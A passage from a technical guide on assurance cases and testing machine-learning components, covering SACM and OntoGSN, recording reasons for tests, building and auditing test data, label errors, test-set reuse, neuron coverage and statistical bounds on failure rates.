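The small model above treats a claim as a single line of text. Safety engineers have more detailed models of arguments, and some are formal enough for software to use.

The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM) is a standard from the Object Management Group (OMG), a software standards consortium. As a metamodel, it defines what a model of an assurance case may contain. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (Wei, Kelly and colleagues, 2019) explains version 2.0. An assurance case in SACM can contain argument packages for the reasoning, artifact packages for the evidence and terminology packages for the vocabulary.

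Wei and colleagues see SACM's link to evidence as one of its main improvements on GSN and CAE. In those notations, a node describes the evidence in ordinary language and has no built-in connection to the evidence itself. SACM has an element for each artifact, with its version and date, and others for the activity that produced it, the people who took part and the technique they used. In the car example, imgSet1 would be an artifact, the tagging of its images an activity, and the use of weather reports a technique. The confidence "middle" would go into a property, a field for anything users want to add. A terminology package could define "misty" once, for example as visibility below 1,000 metres, so that the word means the same in the requirement and the image tags.

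A team would still have to do much of the modelling itself, because SACM's artifact elements are general enough to describe any kind of evidence and include nothing specific to a slice or a detection rate. Wei and colleagues, who are among SACM's principal contributors and recommend it, acknowledge that building a model was also tedious and error-prone while the standard lacked a graphical notation. They advised engineers to draw the argument in GSN and convert it to SACM.

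The standard now includes a graphical notation, according to OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026). Version 2.3, from October 2023, is the current formal version, and a beta of version 2.4 appeared in September 2026. With version 2.3, OMG also added a profile for the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a common notation for software design, so that engineers can use SACM in their existing UML tools.

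*OntoGSN* (Bueno Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues, 2025) instead turns the GSN standard itself into an ontology, with 468 assertions and 58 inference rules. One rule makes a goal invalid if an assumption attached to it is invalid. The rules automatically spread invalidity, but not validity, along the links. This is right, because a goal can have a sound assumption and still lack evidence.

Several of the queries that come with OntoGSN resemble those for the car. One lists the lowest-level goals that have no solution beneath them, and another lists solutions more than 180 days old. A third finds the goals that a defeater challenges. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt part of the argument. In the published example, it is a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets round a language model's safeguards. The query searches the defeater's text for that word, so it would miss a defeater entered as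 "malicious prompt". A controlled vocabulary of the kind SACM provides would prevent this.

OntoGSN also does not check whether the statements in an argument make sense, and neither does the small model for the car. In either, if someone attached an irrelevant document to the night claim as a solution, the claim would drop off the list of unsupported goals. Such queries can establish that a link exists, but a person has to judge whether the linked evidence is any good.

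### Recording the reason for a test

Irrelevant evidence is easier to spot if the person who adds a test has to explain what it is for. *Test Design and Review Argumentation in AI-Assisted Test Generation* (Enoiu and Feldt, 2026) proposes four entries for each test: the goal it contributes to, the claim it is intended to support, the reason it is needed and the evidence that a reviewer can inspect. The proposal is meant for AI assistants that generate hundreds of software tests, often without explaining why a particular test exists.

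The examples come from a program that trips a nuclear reactor's protection system when a reading leaves its safe range. One test feeds in a reading of −56, which should cause a trip. The test's goal is to check a requirement at its boundary, and its claim is that the program trips when the temperature is below the threshold. The reason is that the lower threshold is critical to safety. The evidence consists of the requirement's identifier, the test's inputs and expected output, and the log of the run.

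The other test uses a reading of −54 with two fault signals switched on at once, a combination the specification does not cover. The test exists because experience on a related project suggested trouble when several faults coincide near the boundary. A reviewer who saw only the inputs might well delete it as arbitrary.

The car's conceptual model has no field for the reasons behind the test data, and it would benefit from one. Writing a reason for each of 20,000 images would be impractical, but writing one for each condition would be manageable. The entry for mist might read, "Mist comes off the river on autumn mornings, when children are walking to school." A later reader could then see which misty images matter most, and an engineer who moved the system to a town without a river would know to review the condition.

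Enoiu and Feldt presented the scheme at a workshop in South Korea in May 2026. They have not yet evaluated it on the output of AI assistants, and they warn that a recorded argument may be wrong or useless. AI assistants can also produce plausible but unfounded reasons. A reason therefore does not support the claim by itself, and a reviewer has to check it.

### Whether modelling improves decisions

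Few experiments have compared people who use such models with people who do not. One of them examined the Multi-view Modeling Framework for ML Systems (M3S), which has six linked views of a project, covering its business value, learning task, architecture, performance goals, safety analysis and safety argument. A shared metamodel specifies how the parts of one view correspond to parts of another. A software tool fetches test results and colours each goal to show whether a given version of the component meets it, so that people can trace a poor score to the business aim it endangers.

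M3S's developers first tried it on a classifier for 43 kinds of German traffic sign. No version of the classifier met every target, even after they adjusted the network to correct selected errors. They traced the remaining problem to test images of very poor quality, and suggested leaving some of these out or fitting better cameras. M3S was useful because it connected each option to its drawbacks. But removing difficult images after a failed test will improve almost any score. A team should remove images only if they fall outside an operational design domain that it fixed beforehand, and it should record that reason with the result.

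The developers then ran a controlled experiment with 13 people, split into one group of practitioners and academics and another of students. They randomly assigned the members of each group to work with or without M3S, which made four teams. The control teams received the same requirements in ordinary prose and worked from the command line. Each team had to choose the version of the traffic-sign classifier that best met the requirements, and then try to repair it.

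| Outcome | M3S teams | Control teams |
|---|---|---|
| Time operating the tools to compare versions | About 3 minutes per round | More than 10 and more than 13 minutes |
| Discussion while comparing versions | Almost twice as long as the control teams | Shorter |
| Targets met after repair | All | All but one |
| Positive answers about tracing effects across all the requirements | 88.8% | 12.5% |
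| Positive answers about the repair result | 62.5% | 100% |

The target that both control teams missed was a limit on how often the classifier mistook a 60 sign for an 80 sign. Their classifiers did better than those of the M3S teams on the measures that did not concern such confusions. The M3S teams met every target and gave up some performance that the targets did not require, which is roughly what one would hope for from a model that helps teams keep track of all the requirements.

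The experiment is too small to settle much, however. The times and the repaired classifiers come from only four teams, so one quick or talkative member could have changed the comparison. Both M3S teams ran the repair more than once, which may have helped them meet the last target. M3S also has a graphical interface and retrieves results automatically, which would save time even without a conceptual model. The M3S teams were less confident in their repairs, apparently because the tool hid how the repair worked. A fairer test would give all teams the same interface and number of attempts, and plant a known fault to trace, such as an unreliable attribution method.

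There is also little experience with other kinds of task. *Evaluation of The Generality of Multi-view Modeling Framework for ML Systems* (2024) adds a second case, a system that supports diagnosis from medical images. M3S could handle the differences between the two cases, but its generality and limits still need investigation.

### What the model costs to keep

If a person spent five seconds on each of four attributes for 20,000 images, the tagging would take about 110 hours. Taking some of the tags from the weather report requires almost no human time, so a team might accept "middle" confidence in them. It makes sense to use such quick methods widely, record them, and spend human time on samples of the attributes that important claims depend on. The query that starts from an attribution method will find those claims both before and after something goes wrong.

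The links also need updating whenever somebody retrains the component, adds images or rewrites a requirement. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues warn that this effort deters developers, or leaves them with badly managed cases that create false confidence. An outdated conceptual model may be worse than none, because people will still trust it.

Software may eventually suggest some of the links. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) trained neural networks to predict which elements of an assurance case connect to each other. Given one real link and one false one, the networks ranked the real one higher about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is accurate enough to suggest links to an engineer, but not to add them to a safety case without review.

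Most teams can limit the work by starting small. Scripts can read attributes from the image files and recount each condition whenever the data change, which leaves only the requirements, claims, reasons and assumptions to write by hand. For four requirements and one data set, a spreadsheet with a sheet for each type of item is enough to run all three queries. SACM or an ontology is worth the extra effort when several suppliers must combine their arguments, or when the argument changes too often for anyone to follow the links by eye.

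## Building and checking the test data

Someone had to decide that the test needed 1,000 sunrise images before the query could show that it had only 400. Software can count images, but people have to decide which ones the test needs, obtain them and label them correctly. Mistakes at this stage are hard to notice later, because a flawed test set still produces a score.

### From conditions of use to a sealed set

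The work has seven steps, shown here for the car's pedestrian detector. The team should finish them before it scores the component.

1. List the conditions of use. They come from the operational design domain and a hazard analysis. Ashmore and colleagues separate effects of the environment, such as a fly on the camera lens, from failures elsewhere in the system, such as a cracked lens. The list needs both if the component can receive such images.
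2. Choose attributes and value ranges. Visibility might be clear (over 1,000 metres), misty (244 to 1,000) or foggy (60 to 244).
3. Decide which combinations of values to cover, and how many examples each one needs.
4. Collect the examples, and generate those that are too rare or too dangerous to photograph.
5. Label them, after writing rules for doubtful cases. Ashmore and colleagues ask whether a person walking astride a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist. If two people label each image separately, the rate at which they disagree shows how clear the rules are.
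6. Seal the set. Someone outside the development team stores it, logs every use and records a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files.
7. Audit the sealed set against the plan. If the auditors find faults, the team corrects them and seals a new version.

### Four requirements for the data

Ashmore and colleagues require data to be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. Each requirement suggests a check for the audit.

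| Requirement | Example of a failure | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant: the data match the intended use | A car for British roads, tested on German road signs | Compare the place, season and camera of each recording with the operational design domain |
| Complete: the data cover the conditions of use and their combinations | Each kind of animal appears against only one background | Count the examples of each planned combination and look for large empty regions |
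| Balanced: no class or attribute value is too scarce | Ten cracked parts among 1,000 photographs | Count the examples in each class and for each attribute value |
| Accurate: measurements and labels are right | Inspectors missed the finest cracks | Have other people relabel a random sample, and check the sensors |

Completeness is how well the data cover the conditions of use, while balance depends only on the proportions within the data set. A set of 500 cracked and 500 sound parts has balanced classes, but it is incomplete if all the cracks are on matte parts. Counting is enough to check balance, but Ashmore and colleagues regard measuring completeness as an unsolved problem.

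Some accuracy checks are simple enough to automate. In *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a report from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, Adel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) recommend checking the format, type and range of every field. They point out that a violation can do more damage if it causes no error message, because it may go unnoticed.

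### Representative and covering samples

The team estimates average performance on a representative sample, which contains each condition about as often as it occurs in use. To find weaknesses, the team uses a covering sample, which contains enough examples of every listed condition, however rare. Using either sample for the other's purpose can give misleading results.

In the factory, one part in a hundred is cracked. A representative sample of 1,000 photographs has about ten cracked parts, so one missed crack moves the measured miss rate by ten percentage points. A covering sample with 500 cracked and 500 sound parts gives a much steadier miss rate, but a misleading overall error rate. If the classifier misses 10% of cracks and scraps 1% of sound parts, it misclassifies 5.5% of the covering sample but only about 1.1% of the parts on the line.

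The team can still calculate an average from a covering sample by weighting each slice by its share in use, but only if it drew the examples within each slice at random. If somebody picked the hardest misty images they could find, weighting cannot turn the result into a detection rate for mist. The simplest approach is to keep two sets and record the purpose of each.

### How many combinations to cover

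If the team describes each image by five attributes with three values each, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Testing 100 images of each combination would require 24,300 images, and some combinations might take years to photograph.

Pairwise coverage requires only that every value of each attribute appear at least once with every value of each other attribute. Five attributes form ten pairs, each with nine possible value pairs, which makes 90 value pairs to cover. Each full combination of five values covers ten of them, and the 11 combinations below cover all 90.

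| | Light | Road | Visibility | Distance | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | Clear | 10 m | Bright |
| 2 | Low sun | Wet | Foggy | 10 m | Reflective |
| 3 | Low sun | Snowy | Clear | 50 m | Dark |
| 4 | Night | Dry | Foggy | 25 m | Dark |
| 5 | Day | Snowy | Misty | 25 m | Reflective |
| 6 | Night | Wet | Misty | 50 m | Bright |
| 7 | Night | Snowy | Misty | 10 m | Dark |
| 8 | Night | Wet | Clear | 25 m | Reflective |
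| 9 | Low sun | Dry | Misty | 50 m | Reflective |
| 10 | Day | Wet | Foggy | 50 m | Dark |
| 11 | Low sun | Snowy | Foggy | 25 m | Bright |

At 100 images each, the team now needs 1,100. One image per row would not be enough, since results can vary between similar images.

Pairwise coverage can miss failures that need three conditions at once. Low sun on a wet road appears only in row 2, where fog softens the glare and the pedestrian is close and wearing reflective clothing. If the camera is dazzled only in clear air, this test will not reveal it. The five attributes have 270 combinations of three values, and 11 rows can cover at most 110 of them. Covering them all takes at least 27 rows. To use fewer tests, a team can keep the 11 rows and add rows only for the triples that the hazard analysis identifies as dangerous.

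The same counting can compare two data sets. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) measures which value combinations appear in one set but not the other. A team could use this to find conditions in the test data that are missing from the training data.

### Leakage and near-duplicates

Ashmore and colleagues use "data leakage" to mean that training data contain information the component will not have in use. Their example is a patient identifier, which may have distinctive values for people doctors have already diagnosed. The chalk rings around the factory's cracks were another leak, and testing on photographs with the same rings would not reveal it.

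One sign of leakage is a surprisingly strong correlation between the right answer and something that should be irrelevant. The factory could train a simple model using only the file size, time and camera number of each photograph. If that model predicts cracks better than guessing, the auditors need to find out why.

Test examples can also end up in the training data, as exact copies or near-duplicates. A car camera takes many images a second, so a random split will put almost identical images in both the training and test sets. For language models trained on web text, this problem is called benchmark contamination.

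Suppose 300 of the factory's 1,000 test photographs show parts that were also photographed for the training data, from a slightly different angle. The classifier gets all 300 right, and 670 of the other 700. The overall score is still 97%, but accuracy on new parts is only 95.7%. The usual remedy is to split the data by physical part, or by drive for the car, so that all images of the same part or drive go into the same set. If the score drops after this split, near-duplicates had probably inflated it. Auditors can also use software to find the most similar training image for each test image, then look at the closest matches.

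### Wrong labels

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for wrong labels in ten widely used image, text and audio datasets. They began with confident learning, in which a model predicts the label of each example without having trained on it. The method uses disagreements between the predicted and given labels to estimate how many labels are wrong and which are the most suspect. Five crowd workers then looked at each suspect example, except in the two largest datasets, where only a random sample of the suspects was checked. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

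On average, an estimated 3.3% of labels or more were wrong. The rate was 0.15% in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 5.8% in the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and 10.1% in QuickDraw, a set of sketches. These are lower bounds because people reviewed only the labels that software had flagged as suspect. An average of only 51% of the flagged labels in each data set were wrong, so letting the software change labels without human review would have made many correct labels wrong.

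Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of models on ImageNet or on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. But on the mislabelled examples, larger models tended to reproduce the wrong labels, and they did worse than smaller ones when scored against the corrected labels. Northcutt and colleagues calculate that if such examples became 6% more prevalent in ImageNet, the small network ResNet-18 would outperform the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels. Teams whose own data are noisier than these benchmarks could therefore choose the wrong model.

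For a rare class, a few labelling errors can ruin the measurement. If 1,000 photographs include ten cracked parts, and the inspectors wrongly mark 1% of the sound parts as cracked, about 20 photographs will be labelled "cracked" and half of them will show sound parts. A perfect classifier would then seem to miss half the cracks. The factory should have two people check every photograph labelled "cracked" and a random sample of the rest.

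### Reusing the test set

Developers who try many versions of a component and keep the one with the best test score are partly selecting for luck, since some versions happen to suit those particular examples. The score then overstates performance on new data. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) measured this effect on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two benchmarks that researchers had been reusing for almost ten years. They built new test sets for both by following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran a wide range of published models on them.

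Accuracy on the new test sets was 3 to 15 percentage points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet. Reuse of the old test sets does not fit the pattern of these drops. Newer models had had more opportunity to adapt to the old sets, so they should have lost the most, but they generally lost less. On CIFAR-10, the best model dropped from 98.4% to 95.5%, and a much older type of model dropped from 85.6% to 73.1%. The order of the models hardly changed. Chance could not explain the ImageNet drop either, since sampling error on 10,000 images is at most about one point.

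Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder. When they selected only the easiest candidate images, they recovered the original ImageNet scores almost exactly. This is more worrying for anyone building a test set than overfitting would have been, because a small difference in how people filtered images changed accuracy by more than ten points. The team should include its rules for rejecting images in the plan and keep the rejected images so that auditors can look at them.

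Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) later measured the effect of reuse directly in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They trained 36,000 models, covering eight types on each of five benchmarks. In each run, they trained 30 versions of a model with randomly chosen settings. They then compared the test score of the version that did best on the test set with that of the version that did best on separate validation data. The difference is the inflation due to tuning on the test set.

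| Benchmark | Examples available | Average inflation, by model type (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 60,000 | 0.08 to 0.18 |
| CoLA (grammatical sentences) | 9,594 | 0.20 to 0.85 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 4,076 | 0.99 to 1.58 |
| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 4,000 | 0.72 to 1.56 |
| RTE (whether one text implies another) | 2,767 | 1.26 to 2.81 |

The inflation was generally larger with fewer examples, though differences between the tasks may explain some of this. In 35 of the 40 cases, it was smaller than ordinary variation between runs. When every model had the same advantage, the best model did not change on any of the five benchmarks.

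Fregonara and colleagues infer that researchers can fairly compare models that have all been tuned in this way. This is less useful to someone deciding on deployment, who compares one score with a fixed limit. If the classifier really misses 5.5% of cracks, an inflation of one percentage point would bring its measured miss rate below the factory's limit of 5%. The experiment also used random search, in which one result does not influence the next choice. Engineers who study their errors and then redesign the component learn more from each look at the test set, and could inflate the score further.

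The keeper of a sealed test set can limit the harm from reuse by revealing less about the results. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) cites an argument by Blum and Hardt that reuse does less harm when analysts check only whether they have beaten the previous best model. By the same reasoning, the keeper could report only whether the component passed, and bring in new examples after an agreed number of attempts.

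### Synthetic images

Synthetic images can show conditions that are too dangerous to stage, such as a child running into the road at night. They can also differ from photographs in ways that change a network's output but not a person's judgment. Ashmore and colleagues expect evidence that synthetic examples represent the real world, but they list how to obtain that evidence as an open problem.

The most useful check is to compare the component's results on real and synthetic images of the same conditions. If it finds 95% of pedestrians in synthetic mist but 83% in real mist, the synthetic mist is too easy, and the synthetic score should not be used to support a claim about real roads. Each synthetic condition needs some real examples for comparison, because similar results in mist would not prove that synthetic snow is realistic. The problem is smaller when the claim covers only performance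 in a simulator, as with SMIRK, the pedestrian-braking system whose safety case is discussed later.

### Evidence from a data scientist's notebook

Finding duplicates and wrong labels is usually the job of data scientists, who seldom use the tools in which safety engineers draw assurance cases. Jöckel and colleagues built pyAC to connect the two kinds of work. It runs in Jupyter Notebook, which keeps text, runnable code and its results in one document.

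A pyAC case contains claims, measures and blueprints. A measure is something the team can do to support a claim, and a blueprint gives step-by-step instructions for one way of doing it. In the published example, which uses images of traffic signs, the top claim is that checks during data analysis reduce flaws in the test data as effectively as is reasonably practicable. A narrower claim beneath it concerns data that give the wrong answer for an input. The measure is "Detect incorrect labels and revise them", and the blueprint is to use confident learning to flag suspect labels and then have a person check them.

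When a data scientist runs the blueprint, the notebook records the versions of the data and the model. The data scientist then adds a conclusion stating how many suspects there were and how many were wrong. The completed notebook is the evidence for the claim, and the team can export it to an ordinary assurance-case tool. An assessor can rerun the code instead of trusting a summary.

The example also illustrates a gap that a reviewer should look for. Correcting the labels that a model flags does not show how many wrong labels remain, especially if the model makes the same mistakes as the labellers. If neither the inspectors nor the classifier can detect the finest cracks, confident learning will not flag the labels that miss them. Jöckel and colleagues assign the estimation of remaining flaws to a separate phase, data testing, but their example ends before that phase. They present pyAC as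 a showcase and do not report testing whether it helps data scientists build better cases.

### What ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 asks for

*Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, 2025) applies the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series of software testing standards to AI systems. It requires testers to follow the test processes and documentation requirements in that series, and to determine a suitable treatment for each identified risk that testing can at least partly address.

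A team therefore chooses its tests by listing what could go wrong, judging how likely and how serious each possibility is, and testing for the most important ones. For the factory, one risk is that the classifier misses cracks on polished parts when the lamp is old. The team could check that the test set has enough photographs of cracked, polished parts taken under an old lamp, and then measure the miss rate on them.

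These two checks correspond to test levels that the specification adds to the usual ones. Data quality testing examines the data, and model testing examines the trained model. Both normally come after testers check individual units of code and before they test how the parts of the system work together. A system with several models needs both levels for each model. ISO/IEC also defines test data as separate from training and validation data, which rules out the tuning that Fregonara and colleagues studied. According to a note under its definition of "ground truth", the term does not imply that labels always match reality.

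As with 25059, the team still has to decide how much is enough, and a risk that nobody listed may go untested.

### Metamorphic tests and perturbations

Some useful tests do not need labels, which are expensive. A metamorphic test changes an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, then checks for that effect. If the factory turns a photograph upside down, a cracked part is still cracked, so the classifier's answer should stay the same. ISO/IEC (2020) includes the method in its guidelines on testing AI-based systems.

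Suppose the factory rotates 1,000 unlabelled photographs and the classifier's answer changes for 40 of them. One answer in each of those pairs must be wrong, so the factory knows, without labelling anything, that the classifier made at least 40 errors in 2,000 answers. The true number may be far higher. For example, a classifier that passes every part would never change its answer, so it would score perfectly on this test while missing every crack.

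The assumed relation also has to be true. Turning the photograph turns the shadows too, so if the inspection lamp always shines from the left, the turned image could never occur on the line. A changed answer would then be a real inconsistency, but it might not matter in use.

Perturbation tests make an input gradually harder, for instance by adding blur, noise or darkness, and record how quickly performance falls. The results are informative when the strength of the change corresponds to something physical. The factory's robustness requirement calls for parts to be photographed again under a dimmed lamp. Darkening the existing photographs in software would be easier, but it leaves out the extra noise that a camera produces in poor light. To see whether this matters, the factory could photograph 50 parts under the dimmed lamp, darken the original photographs of the same parts, and compare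 the classifier's answers on the two sets. If the answers differ much, the factory needs to test with photographs taken under the dimmed lamp.

### Neuron coverage

Neural networks have their own counterpart to branch coverage, which *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced. A network consists of many small calculating units, or neurons, each of which produces a number for every input. A test set covers a neuron if at least one of its inputs pushes that number above a chosen threshold:

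neuron coverage = neurons above the threshold for at least one test input ÷ all neurons

Ten randomly chosen inputs ran all the code of the networks in the study but covered fewer than 34% of the neurons. The full MNIST test set of 10,000 images covered only 57.7% to 83.6%, depending on the network. Researchers have since proposed many variants of neuron coverage, and *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) reviews them for language models.

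Higher coverage does not reliably mean a better test. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that earlier successes credited to coverage came from searching for adversarial inputs, which are constructed to fool a network. Its preliminary experiments with natural inputs found no correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of inputs the network got wrong.

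*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tested the assumption more directly by modifying existing methods of generating adversarial inputs so that the test sets would cover more neurons. The sets with higher coverage revealed fewer defects, their images looked less natural, and the network's answers were more biased towards particular classes. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a replication of another critical study, also found that coverage-guided methods uncovered defects less effectively than methods that follow the network's gradients, which indicate the changes to an input most likely to alter the answer.

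*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) argues that high neuron coverage may mean only that the test data resemble the training data, including their omissions. A better coverage formula would not solve this problem, because a network's neurons respond to features it learned from the training data. If no training image shows a wet road at sunrise, the network may have no neuron for that condition, and a test set without such an image could still reach 100% coverage.

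Some defenders of coverage have responded by proposing better measures. *NPC* (2022) measures coverage of the paths through a network that matter most to its decisions, and reports that this coverage rises as testers add inputs that the network gets wrong. This answers the complaint that coverage is unrelated to errors, though a test set with high path coverage may still miss many errors. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) argues that a more recent measure, which its proposers rated above all earlier criteria, is not a coverage criterion because its value has no upper limit, so a tester cannot tell how much remains to be covered.

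*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* measures coverage in the data rather than in the network's neurons, by counting combinations of attribute values, and claims to rebut the critics this way. It gives a good reason to count such combinations, but it does not answer the critics' objections to neuron coverage.

A team can still use neuron coverage to look for gaps in the test data. If a group of neurons responds to many training images but to no test image, somebody should find out what those training images have in common, because the test set may lack a condition that the plan overlooked. The team should not cite high coverage in the argument for deployment as evidence that it has tested enough.

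## Turning test scores into a claim about performance in use

Once the team has sealed and audited the test data, running the component on them may take only minutes. It is harder to estimate how often the component will fail on inputs nobody has collected yet, and how far off that estimate could be.

### Scores by attribute

An overall score applies only to the mix of conditions in the test set, as the factory found with its polished parts, so the team starts by scoring each slice. Trenquier, Ishikawa and Tokumoto (2020), in *Attribute-based Granular Evaluation for Performance of Machine Learning Models*, turn this into a testing method. They divide the possible inputs into parts that a person can name and understand, using attributes taken from the requirements and from assumptions about the environment. Testers can then examine each part separately, much as they test a conventional program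 function by function. Trenquier and colleagues demonstrate the method with simple attributes on two public data sets, CIFAR-10 and the driving images of BDD100K. This suggests the method is practical, but a team still has to find the attributes that matter for its own component.

Some attributes need no human tagging. For example, software can calculate each test image's hue, a number for the colour a person would see, and group the images by it. Researchers who tested an image classifier by attributes such as hue found a weakness they could not have predicted. A team that drafts its argument before training should therefore expect to revise it after the first scores by attribute, by narrowing a claim or improving the component.

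Counting training examples does not reliably show which slices of the data a model handles poorly. Gannamaneni and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic Concept Testing in Autonomous Driving by Extraction of Object-Level Annotations*, used a driving simulator to generate street scenes with detailed tags for each object, and tested a network that picks out the pixels showing pedestrians. An imbalance in the data was not a reliable sign of a weak spot in the network, or the reverse.

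A low score also does not show what caused it. Suppose a detector finds 98% of near pedestrians and 80% of distant ones, both by day and by night. If 80% of the pedestrians in the daytime images are near, but only 40% of those in the night images are, the detector scores 94.4% by day and 87.2% by night. Someone who looked only at the time of day would collect more night images, which would not help. Comparing day and night scores at the same distance shows that the night score is lower because more of the pedestrians are distant.

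### How much a small slice can show

If a component makes three errors on a slice of 60 images, its measured error rate is 5%, and the exact 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 1.0% to 13.9%. If the true rate were at the lower limit, three or more errors would occur only 2.5% of the time. If it were at the upper limit, three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. With 30 errors in 600 images, the measured rate is still 5%, but the interval narrows to roughly 3.4% to 7.1%.

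Small slices also produce false alarms when there are many of them. Suppose the true error rate is 5% in each of 40 separate slices of 60 images, and the team investigates any slice with seven or more errors. A given slice reaches seven by chance about 3% of the time. The probability that at least one of the 40 does is 1 − 0.97⁴⁰, or about 70%.

The standard correction divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of slices. For an overall rate of 5%, each slice may then raise a false alarm at most 0.125% of the time, which increases the threshold to ten errors. But a slice with a true error rate of 12% would reach ten errors only about 18% of the time, compared with 59% for seven. It is usually better to keep the threshold of seven, treat the first round as a search, and retest the suspicious slices on new images, because the team picked those slices for their bad results and their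 first scores probably exaggerate the weakness.

No correction for testing multiple slices is needed if the claim is that every slice meets its limit and the team rejects the component when any slice fails its test. A slice that does not meet its limit has at most a 5% chance of passing its own test, however many other slices there are.

### A bound from zero failures

Some requirements are so strict that the team hopes to see no failures at all. If a component fails on a proportion *p* of inputs, and the tests are independent, the chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To bound the failure rate at 0.1% with 95% confidence, the team needs enough tests that a component failing 0.1% of the time would pass them all only 5% of the time:

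(1 − 0.001)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

About 3,000 tests without a failure are therefore enough. For small rates, a good approximation is *n* = 3 ÷ *p*. If one test fails, the team needs about 4,740 tests in total to make the same claim. The team should decide before testing how many failures it will allow, since adding tests until the result looks acceptable makes the stated confidence too high.

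As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the 95% means that a component with a failure rate above the bound would have at most a 5% chance of producing a clean run this long. This is different from a 95% probability that the failure rate is below the bound, which would require a view, held before the tests, of how likely various failure rates were.

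The factory's limit on missed cracks is looser, at 5%, so 59 cracked parts without a miss would be enough. But a classifier that misses 2% of cracks, well within the limit, would pass that test only 30% of the time. With 500 cracked parts, the factory can allow up to 16 misses at the same level of confidence, and the same classifier would pass about 97% of the time. The factory has to run the test separately for each finish because the limit applies to each one.

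### Reweighting by the operational profile

Once each slice has a score, the team can estimate the error rate for any mix of conditions, as the factory did for matte and polished parts:

expected error rate = sum over all slices of (share in use × error rate in the slice)

Suppose a component errs on 1% of images in clear weather and 8% in fog. On a test set that is 90% clear, its error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 8% = 1.7%. If the weather is clear only 60% of the time in use, the expected rate is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 8% = 3.8%.

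The margin of error also grows. If the test set had 900 clear images and 100 foggy ones, the approximate 95% margin is 0.8 percentage points for the 1.7% figure and 2.2 points for the 3.8% figure. Almost all the uncertainty in the 3.8% comes from the foggy images, which are few and now have four times the weight. If the team had instead collected about 650 foggy images and 350 clear ones, the margin on the 3.8% would have been about one point. Estimating the operational profile before collecting the test data can therefore reduce the margin without requiring more images.

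### Thousands of cells in place of a few slices

Reweighting treats all the images in a slice alike, although a classifier may handle one foggy image and fail on another that looks the same. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, use much smaller slices, which they call cells. They want the probability that the classifier gets the next random input wrong, λ. If Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell *i*, and λᵢ is the failure rate inside that cell, then

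λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

This is the same sum as for clear weather and fog, but with far more terms. In their simplest example, each input is a pair of numbers between 0 and 1, or a point in a square. The calculation has four steps.

1. Divide the inputs into cells. The cells must be small enough that all the points in one cell share the same right answer. In the example, the closest two points with different labels are 0.004013 apart, so Dong and colleagues make each cell 0.004 wide, which gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
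2. Estimate how often inputs fall in each cell. They place a smooth bump over every data point, add the bumps up to get a density, and multiply the density at a cell's centre by the cell's area.
3. Estimate the failure rate in each cell. They draw random points from the cell, run the classifier on them and count the answers that differ from the cell's label. If the cell contains data points, those supply the label. If it is empty, the classifier's own majority answer becomes the label. If it contains points with different labels, they set its failure rate to 100%.
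4. Multiply and add. They also combine the uncertainties from the two estimates to get an upper limit on λ.

For this example the estimate of λ is 0.49%, although the classifier got 1.8% of its ordinary test data wrong. Dong and colleagues attribute the low failure rates within cells to the classifier's robustness. The rule for empty cells may also contribute, because if the classifier is wrong throughout an empty cell, its majority answer becomes the label and the cell counts as perfect. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is a strong assumption when a classifier does very badly in some regions, and suggest paying people to label points there.

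The published upper limit of 0.4899% also looks too low. The stated variance is 0.000004, so the standard deviation is 0.002, and the paper's formula gives about 0.88%. Using 0.000004 as the standard deviation gives the published figure, so either the variance column is mislabelled or the limit should be nearly twice as high.

Images need a different treatment because a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, which makes far too many possible cells. Dong and colleagues compress each image to a handful of numbers with a second network, estimate the density of the compressed images, and turn them back into pictures. They then test small random changes to a sample of these pictures and weight each result by the estimated density.

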